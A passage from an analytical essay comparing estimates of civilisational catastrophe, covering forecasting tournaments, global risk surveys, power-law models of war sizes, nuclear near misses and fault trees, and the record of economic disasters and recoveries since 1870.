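The forecasters also disagreed about which base rate to start from. Most took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, since the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two events in 77 years. One team wrote that the choice of base rate could change the forecast tenfold or more.

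Some forecasters who started from zero used the "rule of three". If something has not happened in *n* years, its annual chance is probably below 3/*n*, because at any higher rate the chance of *n* years without it would be under 5%. For 77 years the limit is about 3.9% a year, which compounds to about 95% by 2100. The record alone is therefore consistent with any probability from almost zero to near certainty, so the forecasters must have used judgement to reach 4% or 8%.

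### What happened to climate change

The invitation to the tournament, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), listed four areas of focus: nuclear war, climate change, biosecurity and artificial intelligence. Participants forecast catastrophe and extinction for the other three areas, but for climate change they forecast only indicators, such as global surface temperature, the share of electricity from sun and wind, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air. Nobody had to estimate the chance that climate change would kill a tenth of humanity, so the results do not show how it ranks against nuclear war.

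The tournament gives a rough indication of how likely forecasters thought a climate catastrophe was. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9%, and the median expert put it at 20%. Subtracting nuclear war leaves about 5 percentage points for superforecasters and 12 for experts, to be split among climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence and everything else. Medians do not strictly subtract, so these remainders are not upper limits on the forecasts for climate change.

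A direct question with the same wording would also have understated the danger of climate change. If warming killed a tenth of humanity at a steady rate over 50 years, only about 1% would die in any five-year period, and the deaths would not count as a catastrophe. The five-year rule suits a nuclear war, in which most of the deaths would occur in the explosions or the first few years of hunger, but it would exclude nearly every slow disaster, including the gradual decay of states.

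### Why neither side persuaded the other

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even with money on offer for persuading others. Several gave practical reasons in comments on the institute's announcement, including having to argue in comment threads instead of talking. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded from memory. Teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another commenter pointed to the dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which left far fewer experts to take part in the debate by the end.

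Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering explanation for the stalemate, which is that people may have been looking for evidence to support what they already believed, and felt freer to do so because an embarrassing result was decades away. If both sides had been weighing evidence methodically, months of exchanging arguments should have moved them closer together. I suspect both explanations are partly right, but only the practical one suggests that a better-run tournament would have produced agreement.

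Participants who gave a high estimate for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that general pessimism accounts for part of every estimate. A ranking is therefore safer when all its figures come from the same people. Comparing one group's estimate for nuclear war with another's for climate change may only show which group is more pessimistic. The experts and superforecasters did differ in background. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken extinction seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

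The form of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would lower estimates by a factor of 1,000.

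### Scoring the forecasts

By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

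The superforecasters and the experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable power cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These errors are some reason for caution about the participants' other optimistic climate forecasts, though two young technologies are a small sample.

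Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so it gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 4% to the experts' 8%. The success of the "no change" rule offers little reassurance about collapse either, because the rule would predict no collapse every year, including the year one happened.

One short-range question was whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. Superforecasters put the probability at 1.5% and nuclear experts at 2%. It did not happen, which favours the superforecasters only slightly, because they had given that outcome 98.5% and the experts 98%, a ratio of 1.005 to 1. If the world reaches 2100 without a nuclear catastrophe, the evidence will be only a little stronger, since the superforecasters will have given that outcome 96% and the experts 92%, a ratio of 1.04 to 1.

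Older forecasts can be checked over longer periods. In 2005 a survey for the US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and the median answer was 20%. No attack occurred, which is consistent with that estimate because it implied an 80% chance of no attack. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts*, scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders, which gives reason to doubt that experts on politics can provide good estimates of political breakdown.

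### A larger survey on nuclear war

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) again surveyed people about nuclear war, this time with many more specialists. They emailed 514 people, and 110 experts completed the first of two surveys, as did 41 superforecasters. Experts needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Participants received $525 on average before any prizes, and the median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

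The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of 401 members of the public said 10%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, a wider spread than the gap between the expert and superforecaster medians.

Ten million deaths is about an eightieth of the number that the tournament required, so the new question should have produced higher probabilities. The experts' 5% by 2045 works out at about 0.24% a year, twice their rate in the tournament. But the superforecasters' 1% works out at about 0.05% a year, slightly below the 0.06% that the tournament's superforecasters implied for a disaster 80 times as deadly. The two panels were different and two years apart, and differences between panels seem to matter as much as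 enormous differences in severity, which is a serious problem for rankings that combine several surveys.

Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events before 2030 would change the forecasts. Fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people would roughly triple the median participant's estimate. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would multiply the estimate by about 2.3. Together, those two medians place about 58% of the total risk in futures where China has invaded Taiwan by 2030. Yet when the experts divided the risk among possible conflicts, the median share for China and the United States was only 10% to 15%. An invasion could be a sign of a more dangerous world without causing the catastrophe, or the answers may be inconsistent. A third of the participants gave at least one forecast that the researchers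 discarded because it was incoherent or contradicted the participant's written reasoning.

Forecasters disagree even more about narrow scenarios. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) gives a baseline probability of 1.3% for nuclear conflict between the two countries through 2030.

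Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, treats nuclear war and climate change alike in one series of questions. Users forecast whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100 and, if it does, whether the cause will be nuclear war, climate change (together with attempts to engineer the climate) or something else. Multiplying the two forecasts would give the probability of each danger causing such a fall, although the five-year limit again makes climate change less likely to qualify. Other Metaculus questions are about the outbreak of war. In June 2026, *Composite model* (2026), a web page that collects such forecasts, listed about 11% for thermonuclear war by 2070 and 35% for a nuclear detonation by 2050. These are not probabilities of collapse, and they have no obvious equivalent for climate change.

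### Four dangers on one list

The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveys people in its network every year. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses 1,302 responses from August and September 2025. The respondents came from business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society, and they assessed 33 risks.

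For 2026, respondents chose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale", so that ranking measures something close to likelihood. For the next two years and the next ten, they rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the averages, so those rankings measure severity.

A similar survey by the United Nations (2024) gathered answers from 1,111 people in 136 countries between February and May of that year. They rated 28 risks from 1 to 7 on how likely each was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and again on how severe the effects would be. The UN combined the two ratings into a score for "importance".

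| Danger | Forum: likeliest crisis in 2026 | Forum: severity over 2 years | Forum: severity over 10 years | UN 2024: importance to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | State-based armed conflict, 2nd | 5th | Outside the top ten | Large-scale war, 10th |
| Climate change | Extreme weather, 3rd | 4th | 1st | Climate change inaction, 1st |
| Economic trouble | Economic downturn, 6th | 11th | 24th | Global financial crisis, 15th |
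| Political division | Societal polarization, 4th | 3rd | 9th | Social cohesion collapse, 20th |

War ranks above extreme weather for 2026 and far below it for 2036. Economic downturn falls from 6th to 24th as the horizon lengthens. People can see the current wars and the current state of the economy, but they can't identify a particular war that will happen in 2035. Warming is forecast, so it is easier to worry about in advance. The lower long-term rankings therefore don't show that wars and recessions become less dangerous after a few years.

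How the surveys define each risk also affects the comparison. The UN's "climate change inaction" means a failure to cut emissions or adapt, and 70% of respondents thought it was already doing significant harm, so they were comparing a current policy failure with a war that might never happen. Political breakdown is spread over several entries. The closest is "state sovereignty erosion", which the UN defines as a government's failure to carry out basic functions such as keeping order. It ranked 23rd, below social cohesion collapse and well below the collapse of the rule of law, which ranked 13th. The Forum groups nuclear weapons with biological and chemical weapons, separately from armed conflict, and only about 1% of respondents chose that entry for 2026.

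Tiny differences in score also separate many of the ranks. In the UN survey, climate change inaction scored 37.2, large-scale war 32.6 and global financial crisis 31.6. The UN seems to have multiplied the two ratings, since adding them could not give more than 14. On that assumption, the typical rating was about 6.1 out of 7 for climate change inaction, which ranked first, and 5.6 for financial crisis, which ranked fifteenth. Financial crisis reached the top ten only among respondents in sub-Saharan Africa and in Latin America and the Caribbean.

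The United Nations published a second edition in September 2026, with about 1,300 respondents in 155 countries. Climate change inaction was still ranked the most important risk. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) explains that large-scale war rose 16 places for imminence, meaning how soon respondents expect the harm. Some 36% expected it within one year and 76% within seven. Global financial crisis rose 12 places on the same measure. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), which carried a story from the UN's own news service, also reported the 16-place rise, but its title gives the impression that war ranked first overall. War did rise in importance, from 10th in 2024 to the top six. Wu (2026), for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that it was the only risk in the top six for importance, imminence, links to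 other risks and lack of preparation.

### Why a rank is not a probability of collapse

In its ten-year question, the Forum asks for a risk's "likely impact" on a scale from 1 to 7, not its probability. Someone who thinks a nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening in the next decade and would be the worst event in history could reasonably answer 7, because the war would be so terrible, or 2, because it will probably not happen. The average mixes both kinds of answer. The UN avoids this problem by asking about likelihood and severity separately, but its likelihood question is about harm to "a large portion of humanity", which a bad recession could cause.

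Another difficulty is that the scale stops at 7. A disaster that kills 10 million people might well deserve that rating, and one that kills 4 billion cannot get a higher one. The scale therefore compresses the differences that matter most for collapse. It favours dangers that are almost certain to do serious harm, such as extreme weather, over dangers that will probably do none but could destroy civilisation, such as nuclear war. One would expect extreme weather to rank above nuclear war on the Forum's ten-year list, as it does, even if every respondent thought nuclear war the more likely cause of collapse.

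The lists also change too quickly to measure risk over a century. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, economic downturn and "geoeconomic confrontation", the use of trade and finance as weapons, each rose eight places on the Forum's two-year list, putting geoeconomic confrontation first. Respondents had just seen a year of tariff disputes and may have been right to worry more about the next two years, but they ranked geoeconomic confrontation 19th over the next ten years.

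## The record of wars and nuclear near misses

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, when only one side had them. The number of past nuclear wars is therefore almost no guide to how often to expect one, and the tournament's forecasters disagreed about whether to start from a base rate of zero. Some researchers instead study the sizes of wars in general and estimate how often one should become a catastrophe. Others study the occasions when nuclear war nearly began and estimate how close each one came.

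### The sizes of wars

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, did the pioneering work on war sizes. From the wars of 1820 to 1945 he concluded that new wars begin at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is a fixed number called the exponent. The lower the exponent, the more common enormous wars are. Once a war has passed a minimum size *x*₀, the chance that it reaches some larger size *x* is

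(*x* / *x*₀)^−(α − 1)

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested Richardson's claims on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts battle deaths and leaves out most civilians. Clauset found that war sizes follow a power law above 7,061 battle deaths, a threshold that 51 of the wars met. The exponent that makes those 51 sizes most probable is 1.53, with a margin of error of 0.07. To test the fit, Clauset generated many artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve, and about 78% of them matched it less closely than the real wars did. The timing of wars passed a similar test.

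With a power-law exponent of 1.53, a war is about 30% as likely to reach ten times a given size as to reach that size. Quantities such as human height do not follow this pattern. Clauset calculates that if American heights followed a power law with their actual average of 1.7 metres, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back much further. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians where historians had counted them. The largest conflicts were so large that the average death toll appeared to be infinite, which is impossible because a war cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the figures to cap deaths at the world's population. The new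 estimate of the average was at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts. On this account, the historical average is too low because the worst wars possible under the pattern have not happened yet.

Cirillo and Taleb's data are weaker than Clauset's. They concede that the usual toll of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high, and they have not published the dataset. But they reran the analysis with randomly altered death tolls and with some conflicts missing, and the pattern held.

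The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they are. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated that if humanity continues to fight 50 wars a century, the chance that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people, is about 13% per century. Clauset's curve gives about 19% for 70 million deaths, which is close for estimates on this subject.

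The way fighting escalates may partly explain the pattern. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, examined annual battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. In any given year, a conflict was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Civil wars tended to die down once they were very large, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. The evidence on wars between states comes from only 18 conflicts that lasted more than a year. If this difference holds, political breakdown within a single country is much less likely than a war between countries to kill on a global scale, unless it draws other countries in.

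### From 7,061 deaths to 820 million

A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, or 49 times the battle deaths of the Second World War. On Clauset's figures, a new war starts every 1.91 years on average, which makes about 52 a century. Some 54% of them, or 28, exceed 7,061 deaths. Each of those 28 has a chance of (820,000,000 / 7,061)^−0.53, or about 0.21%, of reaching 820 million. Multiplying 28 by 0.21% gives an expected 0.058 such wars per century, or a 5.6% chance of at least one.

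The table repeats the calculation with the exponent raised and lowered by Clauset's margin of error. The last column allows for civilian deaths by assuming that total deaths are about 4.4 times battle deaths, as in the Second World War. That ratio uses Cirillo and Taleb's total of 73 million deaths for the war.

| Exponent | War the size of the Second World War | 820 million battle deaths | 820 million deaths including civilians |
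|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 55% | 12% | 23% |
| 1.53 | 37% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 1.60 | 23% | 2.5% | 6% |

*Chance of at least one such war per century*

Changing the exponent by 0.07 roughly doubles or halves the chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity in battle. Changes of up to 0.14 in either direction, which are consistent with the data, give chances from about 1% to 26%. The exponent matters more the further one extrapolates beyond the wars on record.

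Clauset combined many refitted curves instead of relying on one, and estimates a 43% chance of a war the size of the Second World War, compared with 37% in the table. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that Clauset's earlier work gave a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. At a constant rate, that is a chance of about 5% a century, in line with the table.

Such figures are hard to take literally, because the formula has no ceiling and so also gives a 1.7% chance per century of a war with more battle deaths than there are people. Other heavy-tailed curves, such as the lognormal, fit the record about as well and can give different odds for wars larger than any so far. Nuclear weapons were also used in only one of the 51 wars, so the sizes of past wars cannot show whether, on balance, these weapons make enormous wars more likely, because they kill so quickly,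 or less likely, because leaders fear them.

### Is the peace since 1945 luck?

No war since 1945 has come near the size of the Second World War, and historians call this period the "long peace". Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars and drew each war's size at random from the historical record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one since 1940, even though the underlying odds never changed. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to last about another 100 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

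This does not show that nothing changed, because, as Clauset acknowledges, 95 wars are a small sample for such a test. If the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War were constant at 43% per century, the chance of going 80 years without another would be about 64%. If such wars had become impossible, it would be 100%. The long peace is therefore only weak evidence that they have become impossible, favouring that hypothesis by about 1.6 to 1.

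Other researchers have found signs of a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes instead of just the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely turning point. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method that needs no dates chosen in advance and splits the record wherever a split improves the fit by more than a set penalty. In the Correlates of War data, this time including civil wars, they found one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second. In a different dataset, scaled by world population, they found a break in 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) puts the breaks at 1913 and 1946, but its settings favoured dates near 1914 and 1939, so this is not independent confirmation.

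A break on each side of the world wars may mean that the wars, rather than the peace that followed, were the anomaly. The result also depends on the measure used. Fagan and colleagues report that Spagat and van Weezel, who divided deaths by world population, could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline. This dispute has limited bearing on the risk of collapse, because the typical war could have become much smaller without any change in the odds of the very largest wars, and there are too few of those for any of these methods to show whether their odds have changed.

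### Hellman's chain from crisis to war

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors and spacecraft often have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. They break it into smaller failures, some of which have happened, and multiply their probabilities. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) applies this approach to a repeat of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The chain has four steps, and the probability of each assumes that the previous one has occurred.

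| Step | Hellman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Something happens that could set off a major crisis | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis | 33% |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10% to 50% |
| The first use leads to full-scale war | See below |

Multiplying the first three gives a chance of nuclear use between 0.2% and 1% a year, or 18% to 63% over a century. (A review by James Scouras, a nuclear risk analyst at Johns Hopkins University, gives the range as 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the second figure looks like a misprint for 1 in 100.) If the last step also has a 10% to 50% chance, the chance of full-scale war is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or about 2% to 39% over a century.

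These numbers are based on very little history. The first two steps together imply one major crisis every 50 years, which matches the one Cuban missile crisis in the first half-century of the nuclear age. If crises occur at random, one in 50 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman also based the third step on what happened in the Cuban crisis and what the participants said about it, so most of the chain is based on that one event.

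Hellman's result could be too low or too high. It leaves out every other route to nuclear war, which is why he calls it a lower bound, but he may also have overestimated some of the steps, and nobody knows which error is larger. The chain is more useful for showing where people disagree, because anyone who thinks the risk is 100 times smaller has to say which step Hellman got wrong.

### War by false alarm

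Hellman's chain omits inadvertent war, in which a country's warning system mistakenly reports an incoming attack and its leaders launch their own missiles before the supposed attack can destroy them. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) study this danger for the United States and Russia in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*.

Analysts use a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works back to the failures that would cause it. For a war by false alarm, the warning system has to raise the alarm, the people on duty have to fail to recognise it as false in time, and a leader has to order a launch. Analysts multiply the probabilities of failures that must all happen. They add the probabilities, if they are small, when any one failure would be enough, as when either country could launch first. The tree combines the rate of false alarms, the frequency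 and length of crises, and the chance of a launch in response to an alarm into a probability of war per year.

The following numbers are invented to show how the inputs combine. Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year and that the two countries are in crisis 2% of the time. In calm periods leaders would respond to one false alarm in 100,000 by launching, and in a crisis to one in 100. The annual chance of war is then

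2 × (0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01) ≈ 0.042%

That is about 4% over a century, and roughly 95% of that risk comes from the 2% of the time spent in crisis. If crises took up 5% of the time instead, the annual risk would rise to about 0.1%. The result depends heavily on how common crises are, and Barrett and colleagues call the historical information on this "somewhat limited". For US forces, the main case of a significantly raised nuclear alert is again the Cuban missile crisis. Much of the evidence for both the fault tree and Hellman's chain comes from that crisis, so the two methods are less independent than they may look.

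### Do near misses show danger or safety?

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo lost radio contact. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and wanted to fire. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, refused to authorise it. Arkhipov was on that submarine by chance, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that publishes reports on global problems. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a false alarm and did not report them.

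In both cases someone made the right decision, and people draw opposite lessons from this. Some conclude that the safeguards work, because armed forces put people between a warning and a launch so that someone can reject a mistaken warning, and someone has done so every time it mattered. Others conclude that the world depended on one person's temperament and, in Arkhipov's case, on where he happened to be. An accident in North Carolina in 1961 can also be read both ways. A US aircraft dropped two nuclear bombs by mistake, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. The sixth worked, which can be taken as evidence that having six devices was effective or that the devices were unreliable.

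*Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* lists several things that could have escalated the Cuban crisis, including incomplete information and subordinates who acted improperly. It notes that one can use these "close calls" to estimate the risk that deterrence fails. However, they are weak evidence of how likely each one was to end in war. The two incidents above and a 1995 alarm, in which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin decided not to retaliate against what proved to be a research rocket, illustrate this. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all three was 73%. If each had a 1% chance, it was 97%. The absence of war therefore barely helps to choose between the two assumptions, though the first would lead to a risk estimate ten times higher.

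President Kennedy put the chance of the Soviet Union going to war over Cuba at "between one in three and even", according to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019). McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put it at no more than 1 in 100. Neither man knew about the submarine when he made his estimate. Scouras thinks a case can be made for either figure, even with all that historians have learned since.

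### Estimates from zero to certainty

Scouras found the same disagreement wherever people had tried to estimate the likelihood of nuclear attack. In the Lugar survey, answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and only 18 of the 79 experts chose the most popular band, 1% to 9%. Scouras concludes that most of the experts must be wrong, because the true probability can lie in only one band. That follows if there is a single true probability. If the answers are degrees of belief, experts with different information can reasonably differ, but such a wide range still suggests that they shared very little evidence.

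Estimates of the chance of nuclear terrorism are no closer together. The physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of an attack on an American or European city at 20% a year, or about 90% in a decade. David Albright, a specialist on the spread of nuclear weapons, put it below 1% over ten years. Formal models also disagreed widely, with one giving 29% within a decade and another less than one in a million per attempt. Scouras also noticed that people relying on intuition tend to answer either 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition is too coarse for estimating such probabilities.

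The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how close the world is to disaster, misses short crises because its editors reset it only every few years. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, fell in a period when the clock showed the danger declining.

In a later chapter, *Reflections*, Scouras considers historical cases, expert judgement, engineering-style risk analysis and the theory of complex systems, finds that none of them is "a silver bullet", and proposes combining them all. Combining them would help only to the extent that they use different evidence, and most of them draw on the Cuban missile crisis.

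### A global catastrophe, but an existential one?

Scouras is much more confident about how bad a nuclear war could be. It might kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, which makes it a global catastrophic risk. Scouras denies that it is an existential risk, arguing that some people would survive any plausible nuclear war and their descendants would repopulate the planet.

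In 1942 physicists working on the bomb considered whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that this was virtually impossible. In the 1950s the public feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, until scientists understood that its worst effects are limited in place and time. Later, people feared the loss of the ozone layer. The current fear is nuclear winter. Scouras says few scientists regard it as a threat of extinction, although the resulting famine could kill more people than the explosions.

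The failure of three earlier theories is only a weak reason to doubt a fourth, since each depended on different physics. Scouras also writes in the same review that knowledge of the effects of nuclear weapons is "woefully inadequate" for a full assessment, and that the best anyone can do is estimate a minimum. That is hard to reconcile with being sure that the maximum falls short of extinction.

Scouras also uses "existential" to mean extinction, so the argument does not address a war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation. 80,000 Hours considers the worst case more plausible. It puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20% to 50% and the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.01%, which implies that roughly one such war in 2,000 to 5,000 would be an existential catastrophe.

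### Arsenals, treaties and the constant rate

The power-law extrapolation and the near-miss models can forecast this century only if the past rate continues, and the nuclear balance behind that rate is changing. According to 80,000 Hours, the total number of warheads has kept falling only because states are dismantling old ones, and the number they keep for use has been rising since about 2017. China had about 500 warheads in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2020, and US defence analysts thought it might pass 1,000 by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, capped each side at 1,550 deployed. It was due to expire in February 2026, with no provision for an extension.

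Nearly all the near misses that researchers rely on come from a rivalry between two large nuclear powers, and China is now becoming a third. Three powers form three pairs of possible enemies instead of one, but this does not justify multiplying the old rate of near misses by three. Clauset warns against this kind of reasoning because pairs of countries do not start wars independently of one another. China's rise might cause new crises or make the other two powers more cautious, and there is no earlier case to learn from.

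The rate can also change within months. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%. These are one person's judgements, and the second seems high. But even at 17% a year, there would be a 58% chance of avoiding nuclear war for three years, so its absence in the three years after Hellman wrote is only modest evidence against the 17% estimate.

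A larger arsenal does not necessarily mean a more likely war. Scouras points out that cutting arsenals would limit the harm a war could do but might also make leaders less afraid to start one. Growth in arsenals could have the reverse effect, making wars rarer but worse. However, 80,000 Hours notes that international tension leads states to build more warheads and also makes war more likely, so a war this century would probably follow a build-up. If so, multiplying an average probability of war by an average death toll would understate the risk, because wars would tend to happen when arsenals are largest.

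## The record of financial crises and political breakdown

Banks and governments fail far more often than nuclear powers go to war, so researchers can calculate base rates for both kinds of failure. Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, a review of catastrophe lists, describes a catalogue of 153 possible crises, of which 34 are political and 23 economic. Yet neither political nor economic crises are among the eight dangers that came up most often in a survey of 31 books and seven reports on global catastrophic risk. Leaving them out would make sense if they are common but never very severe.

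### Economic disasters since 1870

*Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) uses annual data to count every peak-to-trough fall of at least 10% in gross domestic product (GDP) or consumption per person. It finds 152 such disasters in GDP across 36 countries and 95 in consumption across 24 countries. The average disaster lasted about three and a half years from peak to trough and reduced GDP by 21% or consumption by 22%. A country not already in a disaster had about a 3.6% chance of entering one each year, or roughly three per century.

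GDP per person in these countries grew by 2% a year on average, so a 21% fall wipes out about 12 years of growth. The United States lost 29% in the Great Depression, or 17 years of growth. Germany had lost 74% by 1946, or about 67 years of growth, but West Germany was a rich country within a generation.

| Period | GDP disasters | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% |
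| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 23% |
| Rest of the late 1930s | 3 | 12% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| After the Second World War | 30 | 17% |

*GDP disasters in 39 countries, including three that Barro and Ursúa left out of their main sample because of gaps in the data*

War caused the worst of these disasters. GDP fell by half or more in eight cases, all in the Second World War. It fell by between 40% and 50% in another eight, six of them during a world war. The other two were in Greece before 1914 and in Singapore during the Depression. Barro and Ursúa also matched 112 falls in GDP with falls in consumption. In the 31 where the country was fighting a war, GDP fell by 27% on average, compared with 13% in the other 81.

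Those 81 cases were not all financial crises. Barro and Ursúa suspect that the influenza epidemic of 1918–20 contributed to the slumps of the early 1920s, and they attribute some of Iceland's crises partly to shocks in the fishing industry. Chile's consumption fell by 40% around the military takeover of the 1970s. The 13% is therefore an average across peacetime crises of every kind and crises in neutral countries during wartime.

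The true record is probably worse, because data tend to be missing for the worst years. Malaysia and Singapore have no GDP figures for part of the Second World War, so Barro and Ursúa excluded both from their main sample to avoid making disasters look rarer than they were. An earlier dataset, which many economists had relied on, showed Mexico's GDP following a smooth trend from 1910 to 1919, through revolution and civil war. Russia and China are absent altogether, although both went through revolution and civil war in the twentieth century.

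### How long recovery takes

Reinhart and Rogoff (2014), in *Recovery from Financial Crises*, studied 100 systemic banking crises between 1857 and 2013. In a systemic crisis, runs and bad loans cause banks to fail across the country, and the government usually has to intervene on a large scale. Income per person fell by 11.5% on average, but the median fall was 8.8%, so more than half of these crises would be too mild to count as a disaster under Barro and Ursúa's definition. Income took about eight years on average to return to its previous peak, with a median of six and a half, and in 45% of cases it started falling again before reaching that peak.

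Recoveries have been faster since 1945. An earlier column, *This time is different, again* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012), put the average recovery time at about four and a half years for systemic crises after the Second World War and ten years for 14 episodes of the Great Depression. Both figures count a country as recovered once it regains its old income, even though it has missed years of growth by then. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) estimated that countries eventually regain only about half of the consumption they lose in a disaster. A 20% fall would therefore leave a country permanently about 10% poorer than it would otherwise have been.

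The Great Depression is the worst worldwide peacetime slump on record. In about half of the advanced economies that Reinhart (2010) examined, total output stayed below its 1929 level throughout the 1930s. The crisis of 2007–2008 was milder in most rich countries. US income per person fell by about 5% and took six years to recover, compared with 29% and ten years in the Depression. In Greece it fell by 24%, nearly as much as in the United States in the 1930s, and Reinhart and Rogoff had to assume a recovery date of 2019 because official forecasts showed no recovery by 2018. Yet the Greek government continued to hold elections, collect taxes and run hospitals.

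### Deaths in the Depression and after 2008

In the United States, death rates fell during the worst years of the Depression. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) found that life expectancy rose from about 57 years in 1929 to 63 in 1932. Suicides increased, but deaths from most other major causes did not. People drive less and have fewer accidents at work when business is slack, which helps explain the result. The United States could also still grow more food than it needed.

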